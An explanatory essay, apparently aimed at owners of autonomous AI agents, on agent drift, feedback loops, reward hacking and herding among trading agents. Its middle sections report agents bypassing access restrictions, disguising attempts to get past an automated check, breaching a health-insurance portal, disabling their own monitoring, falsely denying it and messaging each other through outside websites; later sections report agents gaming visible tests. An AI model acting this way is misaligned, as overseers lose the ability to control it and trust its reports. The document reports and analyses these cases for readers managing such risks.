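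Some of the apparent drift may be due to an ambiguous prompt. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly until the researchers stated that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held. Before that, its instructions could reasonably be read as allowing it to leave those shares alone.

The score also counts every departure from the assigned goal as a failure. In a second setting, set in an emergency department, the assigned goal was to see insured patients first, and the pressure was to see the sickest first. An agent that gave in would have scored badly for doing what most people would want. For an owner who has set a decent goal, the fund experiments are the better guide, and they are fairly reassuring about new models that start with a clean history. But thirty steps is a short run, which an agent making a dozen decisions an hour would finish in two and a half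 hours.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the best public account of much longer runs. It describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not covered.

The model once worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, and it followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way around the restriction on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then submitted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several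 later record entries used the method.

On another task, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automatic check blocked the attempt, the model disguised it and tried again. It wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the check.

OpenAI paused access to the model. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. So drift still affects recent models on runs much longer than those Menon and colleagues tested, and developers can reduce it. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole session, then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed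 to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low severity rating was partly due to luck.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The most serious for people outside the company was probably the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent got into the portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Both descriptions are fair. The people responsible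 for the portal went about three months without knowing there was a breach to investigate.

Like the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, these 19 cases don't provide a failure rate, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. In September the company was planning a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover them. Counts from different companies are also hard to compare. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by an evaluation group, 21 of the 24 incidents from public sources come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. That mostly reflects how much each company had published when the group compiled the list. The group could not rule out that companies had missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

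### Over-persistence or a wrong goal

Some agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be benign "over-persistence", meaning the agent tries too hard to finish its task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Some of the evidence fits that reading. The unwanted actions in the July account mostly served the assigned task. The model that disguised its attempt was open about doing so, which would be odd for an agent with a hidden purpose. Other incidents fit either reading. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes OpenAI agents that communicated with each other through comment boards on outside websites, against the instructions of their evaluation, though they did not hack the sites.

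Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, is more pessimistic and thinks such behaviour reveals fundamentally misaligned models. On this view, training a model never to give up taught it to treat restrictions as problems to solve. In the monitoring cases, an agent falsely denied what it had done, which favours his view. A denial doesn't help an agent finish a task unless it expects that telling the truth would get it stopped.

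The two readings are closer than they sound, because an agent that puts finishing the task above its owner's limits is already pursuing something the owner doesn't want. OpenAI accepts this and calls its incidents "misalignment" in a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The readings differ on how far the wrong goal extends. If the agent only overvalues finishing, it should respect limits when the task is easy or when it has an acceptable way to report failure. If it has little regard for limits in general, making the task easier won't make much difference. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same opportunities to overstep on easy, hard and impossible tasks. The published cases can't settle the question because they include only occasions when something went wrong.

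The answer matters a great deal to developers, who have to decide what to train, but less to an owner deciding whether to leave an agent alone, because a restriction that a persistent agent can get around is unsafe on either reading. The evidence may also become harder to collect. The July model wrote out its intentions, but Fortune reported that OpenAI's evaluations of a later model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

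### Whether training on principles carries over

Developers can train a model not to repeat each failure they find, but that leaves the failures nobody has found yet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried to teach older Claude models the reasons for behaving well. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits.

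The direct training improved the score but not what it was meant to measure, as one would expect when training on a proxy. The advice training is more encouraging. Giving advice is a different task from resisting temptation, so the model had probably learned something broader than a list of right answers.

Running a shop for six weeks is very different from responding to a fictional dilemma, which is usually easy to recognise as a dilemma. The discount codes in Anthropic's shop and the contest entry on GitHub looked like ordinary work, and an agent can't apply a principle if it doesn't recognise that the situation calls for one. Anthropic's researchers have become cautious about how well alignment training carries over to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often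 change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This admission is more credible because Anthropic has good reason to want such training to work.

Hall's idea of training trading agents on the rule book would need the same kind of test. A firm could leave some market-abuse rules out of the training, explain the purpose of the others, and see whether the agent avoids the trades that the omitted rules forbid. The grocer can't retrain her agent, but she can test it in a similar way. Before leaving it unsupervised, she could have a friend pose as a supplier and offer it a generous discount for doubling the yoghurt order.

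## Finding feedback loops before the agent starts

An agent with the right goal can still fail if its actions change the information it reads. The grocer's agent uses the till records to decide how much milk to order, but the till can't record a sale of milk that wasn't on the shelf. Suppose customers want 12 crates a day and the agent, to avoid waste, orders 95% of what sold the day before. It orders 11.4 crates, sells them all, and orders 10.8 the next evening. After two weeks the shop sells about half the milk its customers want. The grocer could have found this loop on paper before the agent placed an order.

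### Tracing the circuits

1. List everything the agent reads, including its own notes and error messages.
2. Mark each item that its actions can change, even slowly or through somebody else.
3. Trace each marked item from the agent's action back to what it reads. A change that comes back as a further change in the same direction makes the loop reinforcing. One that comes back as a change in the opposite direction makes it correcting.
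4. Estimate the gain of each loop, and how long a change takes to come back.

| What the grocer's agent reads | Can its actions change it? | The circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | No | None |
| Till records | Yes | A small order empties the shelf, which lowers recorded sales and the next order |
| Storeroom count | Yes | A large order fills the storeroom, which lowers the next order |
| A rival shop's prices | Yes, if the rival watches hers | A rise in one shop leads to a rise in the other, and back again |
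| Its own notes | Yes | A wrong note becomes the basis for later decisions and later notes |

Loops that pass through somebody else's software are the easiest to miss, because the owner can't read the other program's rules.

The gain around a circuit is the product of the gains of its links. If the rival matches 80% of the grocer's price rises and her agent matches 90% of the rival's, the gain is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. She can also measure gain in a simulation by running the same week twice, adding ten crates to one order in the second run, and comparing the next orders. If they differ by seven crates, the gain is about 0.7.

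She should try this under several conditions, because she would find no loop if she tested only in a week of plentiful stock. The milk loop has a gain of 0.95 while the shelf sells out every day, but a gain of zero when milk is left over, because sales then equal what customers want.

### When a loop settles

A simple loop follows this rule:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + u

Here *x* is the quantity going round the loop, *t* counts the trips, *g* is the gain, and *u* is the input from outside on each trip. If *x* settles, it is the same before and after a trip, so x = g·x + u, which gives x = u/(1−g). Each trip multiplies the distance from that value by *g*, so the distance shrinks only if *g* is between −1 and 1.

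The table starts from zero and adds 2 on every trip.

| Gain | After 10 trips | After 50 trips | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 13.0 | 19.9 | Settles at 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | Grows by 2 every trip |
| 1.1 | 31.9 | 2,328 | Grows faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Settles at 1.33 after overshooting both ways |
| −1.1 | −1.5 | −111 | Swings ever wider |

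An estimated gain just below 1 is a reason for caution. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final value from 20 to 40, and if the estimate is even slightly too low, the loop may never settle.

A loop can also settle at a bad value. The milk loop has a gain of 0.95 and no outside input, so its orders settle at zero. If the agent added one crate to every order, the formula would give 1/0.05, or 20 crates. Orders would rise until the shelf stopped selling out, and the loop would then disappear.

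### How delay makes a correction overshoot

A correcting loop can also go wrong if the agent acts again before its last correction has taken effect. Suppose the grocer wants 100 boxes of eggs in the storeroom each evening, and a bad delivery leaves her 10 short. Every evening the agent orders the usual amount plus any shortage or minus any surplus. If deliveries come the next day, the shortage is gone by the following evening.

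If orders take three days to arrive, the agent sees the same shortage on three evenings and orders 10 extra boxes each time, so 30 extra boxes arrive to fill a gap of 10.

| Delivery time | Stock compared with the target, at each successive extreme |
|---|---|
| One day | −10, then 0 |
| Two days | −10, +10, −10, +10, and so on |
| Three days | −10, +20, −40, +70, then −100 when the eggs run out |

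When deliveries take three days, the storeroom runs out of eggs 18 days after the bad delivery. The same rule would have worked with a faster wholesaler.

The agent could correct only part of the gap each evening. If deliveries take *L* days, the swings die out when it corrects less than 2·sin(π/(4L−2)) of the gap, with the angle in radians. That limit is 62% for three-day deliveries and 24% for seven-day ones. Counting the eggs already on order works better, because the agent then orders the 10 extra boxes only once.

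### The $23.7 million book

In the spring of 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers were offering new copies at much higher prices, profnath for $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook for $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

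In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes working out the two sellers' pricing rules by watching the book's Amazon page. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each cycle therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268.

| Cycles after the first sighting | Bordeebook's price by this rule | Price in Eisen's account |
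|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.79 million | Nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23.70 million | $23,698,655.93 |

The price peaked on 18 April, within $50 of the figure calculated for the tenth cycle. By then, 11 bordeebook mark-ups and ten small profnath cuts had taken the price from profnath's $1.73 million to nearly 14 times that amount.

Each rule had a plausible purpose. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if somebody ordered one. Neither seller could have calculated the loop's gain from its own rule alone, but either could have noticed that its price was doubling every three days. If the price started near $135, it had been climbing for about six weeks before Eisen's laboratory noticed.

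On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so its rule was evidently still running. Resetting a price doesn't change the loop's gain. If profnath's rule had stayed on too, the book would have passed $1 million again in 38 days.

Two sellers who each charged 0.9983 times the other's price would have had a gain below 1, but their prices would have drifted towards zero, so a pricing rule also needs some connection to what the book is worth. If bordeebook had charged $50 plus 0.635 times profnath's price, the gain would have been about 0.63 and its price would have settled near $137.

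### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also change the data used to make the next one. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such forecasts performative. In their example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose 4% of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, but the bank charges more when it forecasts more defaults, and each percentage point it forecasts causes another half point of defaults. A forecast of 4% produces 6% defaults. The bank retrains its model on the new figures, forecasts 6% and gets 7%. With more retraining, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 8%. This equals u/(1−g), where u = 4 is the default percentage at the lowest interest rate and g = 0.5 is the number of points of defaults caused by each point forecast. An auditor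 would find the model perfectly accurate, even though the extra interest causes half the defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which repeated retraining settles. It uses three numbers:

- ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error measure can change as the model or the data change.
- γ is the least amount by which the error measure curves upwards around its lowest point.

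If ε < γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable model. Each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the size of the gain. A large γ helps because the best model then moves less when the data shift. For a single forecast judged by its squared error, β equals γ, so the bank's retraining converges if ε < 1. In the example, ε is 0.5.

Above the limit, retraining may never settle. If all of a traffic app's users take whichever road it shows as clear, that road fills up. The app then shows it as congested, everybody avoids it, and it empties again. If the app were retrained each day on the previous day's traffic, it would alternate between two wrong forecasts forever.

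The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same response, but borrowers' responses change as they learn how to look creditworthy. A stable model may also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the largest error of all the available models, after accounting for each model's effect on the data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges in a wider range of cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

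*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this work, notes that in practice people stop retraining when the changes become small. But if the gain is close to 1, the forecast can still be far from where it will settle. If the latest round moved the forecast by one unit, later rounds will move it one more unit in total when the gain is 0.5, and 99 more when the gain is 0.99.

### Markets made of forecasts

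Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tested language models in two laboratory markets similar to the one Saxena and colleagues used, again with six forecasters and 50 periods. Apart from a little random noise, the price followed one of these rules:

reinforcing market: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

correcting market: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

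The reinforcing market resembles a stock market, where people who expect higher prices buy and push prices up. The correcting market resembles farming, where high expected prices lead growers to plant more, which pushes prices down. Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60. If everyone uses the last price as their forecast, the gain is +0.95 in the reinforcing market and −0.95 in the correcting market.

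| Forecasters | Reinforcing market | Correcting market |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | Large swings, which sometimes settled | Settled within about 10 periods |
| GPT-3.5 | Large, slower swings that did not settle | Settled after about 25 periods |
| GPT-4 | Soon settled slightly above 60 | Settled after 10–15 periods |

The two gains have the same size, so the market rule alone can't explain why the correcting market settled faster. The forecasters' habits are also part of the loop. Suppose each forecaster predicts the average of the last forecast and the last price. In the correcting market, the two lie on opposite sides of 60, so their errors nearly cancel and 98% of the error disappears in one period. In the reinforcing market, they lie on the same side, and only about 2% disappears.

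Following trends makes the reinforcing market even less stable. If everyone forecasts the last price plus a multiple of its latest change, the swings grow whenever that multiple exceeds 1.05. People in the reinforcing market used an average multiple of 0.67, below that limit.

The language models' written reasons did not always match their forecasts. One price bubble among GPT-3.5 agents stopped growing when an agent wrote that it expected the price to keep rising but entered a lower forecast than before. The mismatch was probably random, because the researchers had set the models to give varied answers.

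Memory also changed the outcome. GPT-4 always had the full price history, but it failed to settle in either market when it could see only its most recent reasoning. It settled when it could see at least three rounds of reasoning. Shortening an agent's memory to save money may therefore make a stable loop unstable.

The researchers ran these models in March and April 2024, so the results don't show how current agents forecast. They are better evidence that a loop's behaviour depends on both the market and the agent, and that an owner should repeat the test after changing either. (Crashes can follow when many traders react alike, which is a problem of its own.)

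### Errors that an agent reads back as facts

An agent working alone can form a feedback loop with its own earlier output. The 63% chance of a 1,000-step task going wrong was calculated by assuming that each step had the same small chance of error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the chance of error at each step can rise as errors accumulate.

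In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. They then rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on the hundredth turn, even when judged only on that turn's addition. Larger models handled long histories better but were still vulnerable to their own mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But some reasoning models in the simulated investment funds still had trouble recovering from another model's mistakes.

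Written notes can preserve an error for much longer. In Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), false statements about a Pokémon game got into the model's goals and summaries. They often took a very long time to undo, and the model could become fixated on impossible goals.

*MemDoctor* (2026) tracked planted errors through a small model's memory. Distorted facts were still there at the end of 80% of conversations, and the model cited the false note in 97% of the answers it got wrong. When asked to find the fault without being told that an answer was wrong, it found none in two-thirds of cases. Asking an agent to check its work against its own notes is therefore a weak safeguard.

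Deleting a bad note may not be enough either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that draw general rules from past tasks and apply them to new ones. A faulty rule shapes the next task, and the agent may then draw the same rule from the record of that task. Agents that instead wrote fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it succeeded more often in all four comparisons. The largest gain was from 26.7% to 54.7%, and the smallest was from 92.7% to 96.0%. Both designs kept records of past tasks, so discarding the rules weakens the loop without removing it.

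*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured when false notes take over an agent's store of notes. The agent answered questions from a few randomly chosen notes, added each answer to the store and never deleted anything. Most stores ended up either mostly true or almost entirely false. If an agent reads *k* notes at a time, adds one and receives no outside facts, false notes can take over when it copies falsehoods more than 1/*k* of the time, which is a tenth of the time for an agent that reads ten notes. This rule predicted the direction of change in 353 of 360 runs with real facts.

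A filter that admitted only notes consistent with the existing ones made matters worse, because once most notes were false, it kept out true ones. The timing of outside checks mattered more than their number, since the first few steps often set the direction. Real agents usually search for relevant notes instead of drawing them at random, and this kind of search changed the takeover rate by 50 percentage points. The exact threshold may therefore not apply to real agents, but checking notes early takes little effort.

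### Retries and rising scores

When a step fails, an agent typically reads the error message and tries again. This helps if a connection dropped, but not if a password has expired. With an expired password, each failure leads to an identical one, so the loop has a gain of exactly 1. An agent that retries every ten seconds from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, at five cents an attempt, makes 22,320 attempts and spends $1,116.

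The cost grows faster if the agent rereads its whole history on each attempt. If every attempt adds 2,000 tokens (the units of text that companies charge for), the agent reads about 10 million tokens over 100 attempts, compared with 200,000 if each attempt started afresh.

Repeated revision can also waste money by continuing after quality stops improving. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), quality stopped improving after about three rounds of feedback while processing time kept growing. *GIER* (2025) had a model revise its answers to a test of scientific claims. The share of relevant evidence it found rose by 8.3%, 5.4%, 1.7% and 0.1% in the first four rounds, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. Newer agents can make progress on one problem for hours, so three rounds isn't a general limit. But an agent that keeps rereading the same material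 without a new test result or fact has little reason to continue.

A score can also keep rising while the work gets worse. Suppose the grocer's agent writes a daily email to customers and revises its style according to how many people click. "Fresh bread today" becomes "Last chance for bread", then "Bread shortage", and clicks rise as customers lose trust in the shop. The agent learns only from the results it reads, so the model's weights never change. This problem is called in-context reward hacking, and *COBALT* (2026) traces research on it to work by Pan and colleagues in 2024. In *COBALT*'s coding tests, the latest models still often adapted their programs to faulty feedback.

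*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how the problem grows with repetition. Agents repeatedly revised programs to improve their results on public tests, while the researchers kept other tasks hidden. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the runs had improved on the public tests but not on the hidden tasks. After 100 steps, 57.8% had. Asking the agent to criticise its own work helped in some settings and made the problem worse in others.

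*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 30 larger programming tasks. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, which checked features one at a time, but did much worse on hidden tests that combined them. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs.

Both studies count any such gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that honestly fails to make two features work together produces the same gap as one that cheats, and weaker models had larger gaps in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Either way, the owner has a program that doesn't work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how the score relates to an independent measure of quality. For the grocer's emails, that could mean comparing clicks with complaints and repeat visits each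 week. If clicks rise while repeat visits fall, she should stop the revisions.

### Agents that keep computer systems running

Companies may soon have agents respond first when a website fails, and call a person only if the agents can't fix it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that such an agent is a controller, like the automatic systems in an aircraft. It reads the state of a system and acts to keep it healthy. A controller that can handle many different faults has to be complex, so when it meets a fault it can't handle, people find it harder to understand.

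He expects agents to fix many problems, but he worries that one day an agent will attempt a repair that makes an outage worse, and keep trying. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did, possibly while the agent is still acting.

This is a forecast rather than a report of an incident, and people make the same mistake, as Knight Capital's engineers did when they spread their faulty code to seven more servers while trying to repair it. But the arithmetic of gain and delay supports him. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 850 arrive. One server slows down, so the agent restarts it, which takes five minutes. The other nine can just handle the load, at about 94 requests each. If the agent checks again after a minute, sees that the site is still slow and restarts a second server, the remaining eight receive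 106 requests each and slow down too, so they also appear to need restarting.

The same repair would be harmless with twice as many servers, so a test on a quiet night could miss the problem. The owner should test the agent at the heaviest load she expects, and make it wait until a restarted server is running again before it restarts another.

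## Checking what happens when many agents react alike

A bot that sells 50 shares whenever their price falls by 4% does little harm on its own, because a busy market easily absorbs such a small order. If 100,000 accounts run the same bot, 5 million shares go on sale at once. The price falls further, and the bots sell for much less than any owner saw in testing. This is called herding, which happens when many traders copy each other or react to the same signals in the same way. An owner can't find this problem by testing one agent alone.

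### Why a larger crowd may not average out

The mistakes of a large crowd cancel only if they are unrelated. Let σ be the standard deviation of one agent's orders, meaning how much they typically vary. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average order of N agents adds up N variances and N(N − 1) shared terms, then divides by N²:

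variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = σ²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

As N grows, the 1/N term shrinks toward zero, but the variance never falls below ρσ². The table lists the standard deviation of the average order as a multiple of σ.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

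Suppose 1,000 bots each place orders that typically vary by 100 shares. Their combined order typically varies by about 3,200 shares if the bots are independent, and by about 55,000 if the correlation ρ between any two bots' orders is 0.3. At that correlation, increasing the number of bots to a million barely lowers the variation per bot. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two bots, makes the combined order of 1,000 bots vary more than three times as much as if they were independent.

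Estimates of the correlation between AI agents are much higher than 0.01. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a simulation of automated wealth management, Kohli (2026) calculates that however many AI advisers there were, their views would be worth those of about two independent investors. The number is this low partly because one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. But it would still be only 3.5 with many equally popular providers, because different companies' models tend to agree. Both of Kohli's figures assume that 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from the individual client.

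The formula treats ρ as fixed, which may be too optimistic. In Kohli's data on 20 large American companies, the average correlation between share returns was 0.18 on calm days and 0.48 on the most volatile ones. If agents' orders behave the same way, an owner who measures their correlation in a quiet month will underestimate what it would be in a volatile one. The formula also leaves out what happens when the agents then read the price that their own orders have just changed.

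### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of trading programs together worsening a market fall is the flash crash of May 2010, long before anyone traded with language models. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September.

Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using both people and programs that considered price and time.

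High-frequency traders, who hold positions only briefly, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts and began selling it at 2:41, while the program was still selling. With few other buyers, they then traded rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

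The selling program counted those trades as volume. For every 10,000 contracts that changed hands, it tried to sell about 900, even if the same few firms were trading the same contracts back and forth. This was a reinforcing feedback loop, which the company could have found beforehand by asking whether its own sales might raise the volume the program measured.

Buyers were also leaving, and offers to buy E-minis shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. In the share market, many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply so staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the remaining buyers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was about 9.2% below the previous day's close.

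At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices soon began to recover. The selling program ran until 2:51, so it sold many of its contracts while prices were rising. By about 3:00 most shares were back near their earlier prices.

In their report, the regulators described the mutual fund company's program as the start of the chain of events. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun later found that the high-frequency traders had traded the same way as on the three previous days. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to placing such orders, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin judged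 it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The selling program didn't stop prices from recovering, so its orders alone can't explain the fall, but those orders were much more dangerous when buyers were scarce. The most useful finding for an agent's owner is that the high-frequency traders' programs worked normally for three days and then helped spread a crash without changing their behaviour. The programs in this crash also had different owners, purposes and code, but these differences did not protect the market.

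### Whether language models follow the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), who work in the US Federal Reserve system, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. They gave the task to four language models and averaged the results. Each trader receives a private signal about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, and also sees how others have traded. When a trader ignores the signal because of others' trades, economists call this an information cascade.

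The models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their own information, they usually traded against the crowd.

The models traded too independently. Other people's trades contain information, so following them is sometimes the most profitable choice. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some cases where that was profitable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that they still missed most of those opportunities and made more unprofitable cascade trades than before. A bank would probably add similar guidance before using such an agent, so the results without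 it may be too reassuring.

Even profitable herding can destabilise a market. Depositors who follow others out of an insolvent bank make a good decision, but the rush may force the bank to sell assets cheaply and may frighten the depositors of a sound bank.

Another version of the experiment changed only the colours of the signals. The models did about as well as before when green meant the asset was probably valuable, but they made very few rational decisions when red meant the same thing. They had apparently learned from human writing that red is bad. Many of these agents could therefore make the same mistake at the same time without copying one another, and a test for copying alone would miss it.

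### When every agent reads the same story

Each agent in the Federal Reserve experiment had its own information. Ross and colleagues studied what happens when agents lack private information. They gave seven models 64 trading situations that varied in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They asked each model five times and averaged its answers. Then they removed the part of each answer that the price-value gap could explain, and measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

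The remainders matched more closely for pairs of more capable models. A pair's average score on a general knowledge and reasoning test explained much of the difference between pairs, while sharing a developer made no clear difference. Averaging any number of these models would remove no more than about half the variance of a single model's remainder, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.48 in the formula above.

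This is decent evidence that using several companies' models gives less protection than it seems. The link with capability is less certain. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, and the weakest models may have matched the others poorly because their answers were erratic. The remainder can also include sensible reactions to trends or analysts' opinions, which good traders should have in common.

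Ross and colleagues then put agents into their simulated market. When the information was accurate, agreement helped, and the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. With only language models trading, the typical gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an asset worth about 100. Sonnet is the more capable model, but it traded more cautiously and so corrected the price more slowly.

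The result reversed when every agent read eight comments a round claiming that the displayed value was too high. The price in a market made up entirely of language models was then five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders. With harmless commentary, all the agents' orders had moved the price in the right direction, but with the false commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's did. After the true value rose, many agents concluded that the asset was overpriced and sold it when they should have bought.

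The false commentary was unusually persuasive because all eight comments agreed, they recommended trading on a lower value, and no other source contradicted them. Real news is rarely so unanimous, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real markets. But the experiment shows that the same agents can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on what they read.

Wang and Saxena also simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way the three models in their headline test had. One fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The automatic trading pause that American exchanges apply to large companies' shares did not trigger in any of 300 runs.

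Even without fake news, 400 agents that sold because prices were falling deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. The number of agents it would take to do this in a real market depends on how much they hold and how many other buyers there are.

### Agents deciding whether to leave a fund

Acting alike matters most when agents gain by leaving before others do. Suppose each investor in a fund can take out $100 now or wait. Those who wait get $110 if everybody stays, but $80 if half the investors leave, because the fund has to sell its assets cheaply to pay those who leave. Each investor does best by doing what the others do, so everybody staying and everybody leaving are both stable outcomes, and the fund's assets don't determine which one happens.

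In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had two types of AI investor play a game of this kind. One type used Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. The other was a language model that reasoned about the situation. Both types stayed in the fund when it was clearly strong and left when it was clearly weak.

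The language models and the trial-and-error learners diverged when the researchers added a risk that the fund would default, without changing the average return. The language models reasoned about averages and were largely unaffected. The trial-and-error learners left far too often, even when the fund was strong. To see why, suppose staying earns $10 in 19 rounds out of 20 and loses $50 in the other, an average gain of $7, while leaving always earns $5. A program whose estimate for staying is $10 stays until it loses $50. If it then averages its old estimate with the latest result, the new estimate is a $20 loss. It leaves from then on, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate.

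The outcome with language models, by contrast, was hard to predict when a fund was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. Copies of a model with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. They became more consistent when each copy received a slightly different private signal about the fund's strength, because the signals helped them make similar predictions about the others. Separate information kept agents from following the crowd in the Federal Reserve experiment, but here it made their decisions more alike.

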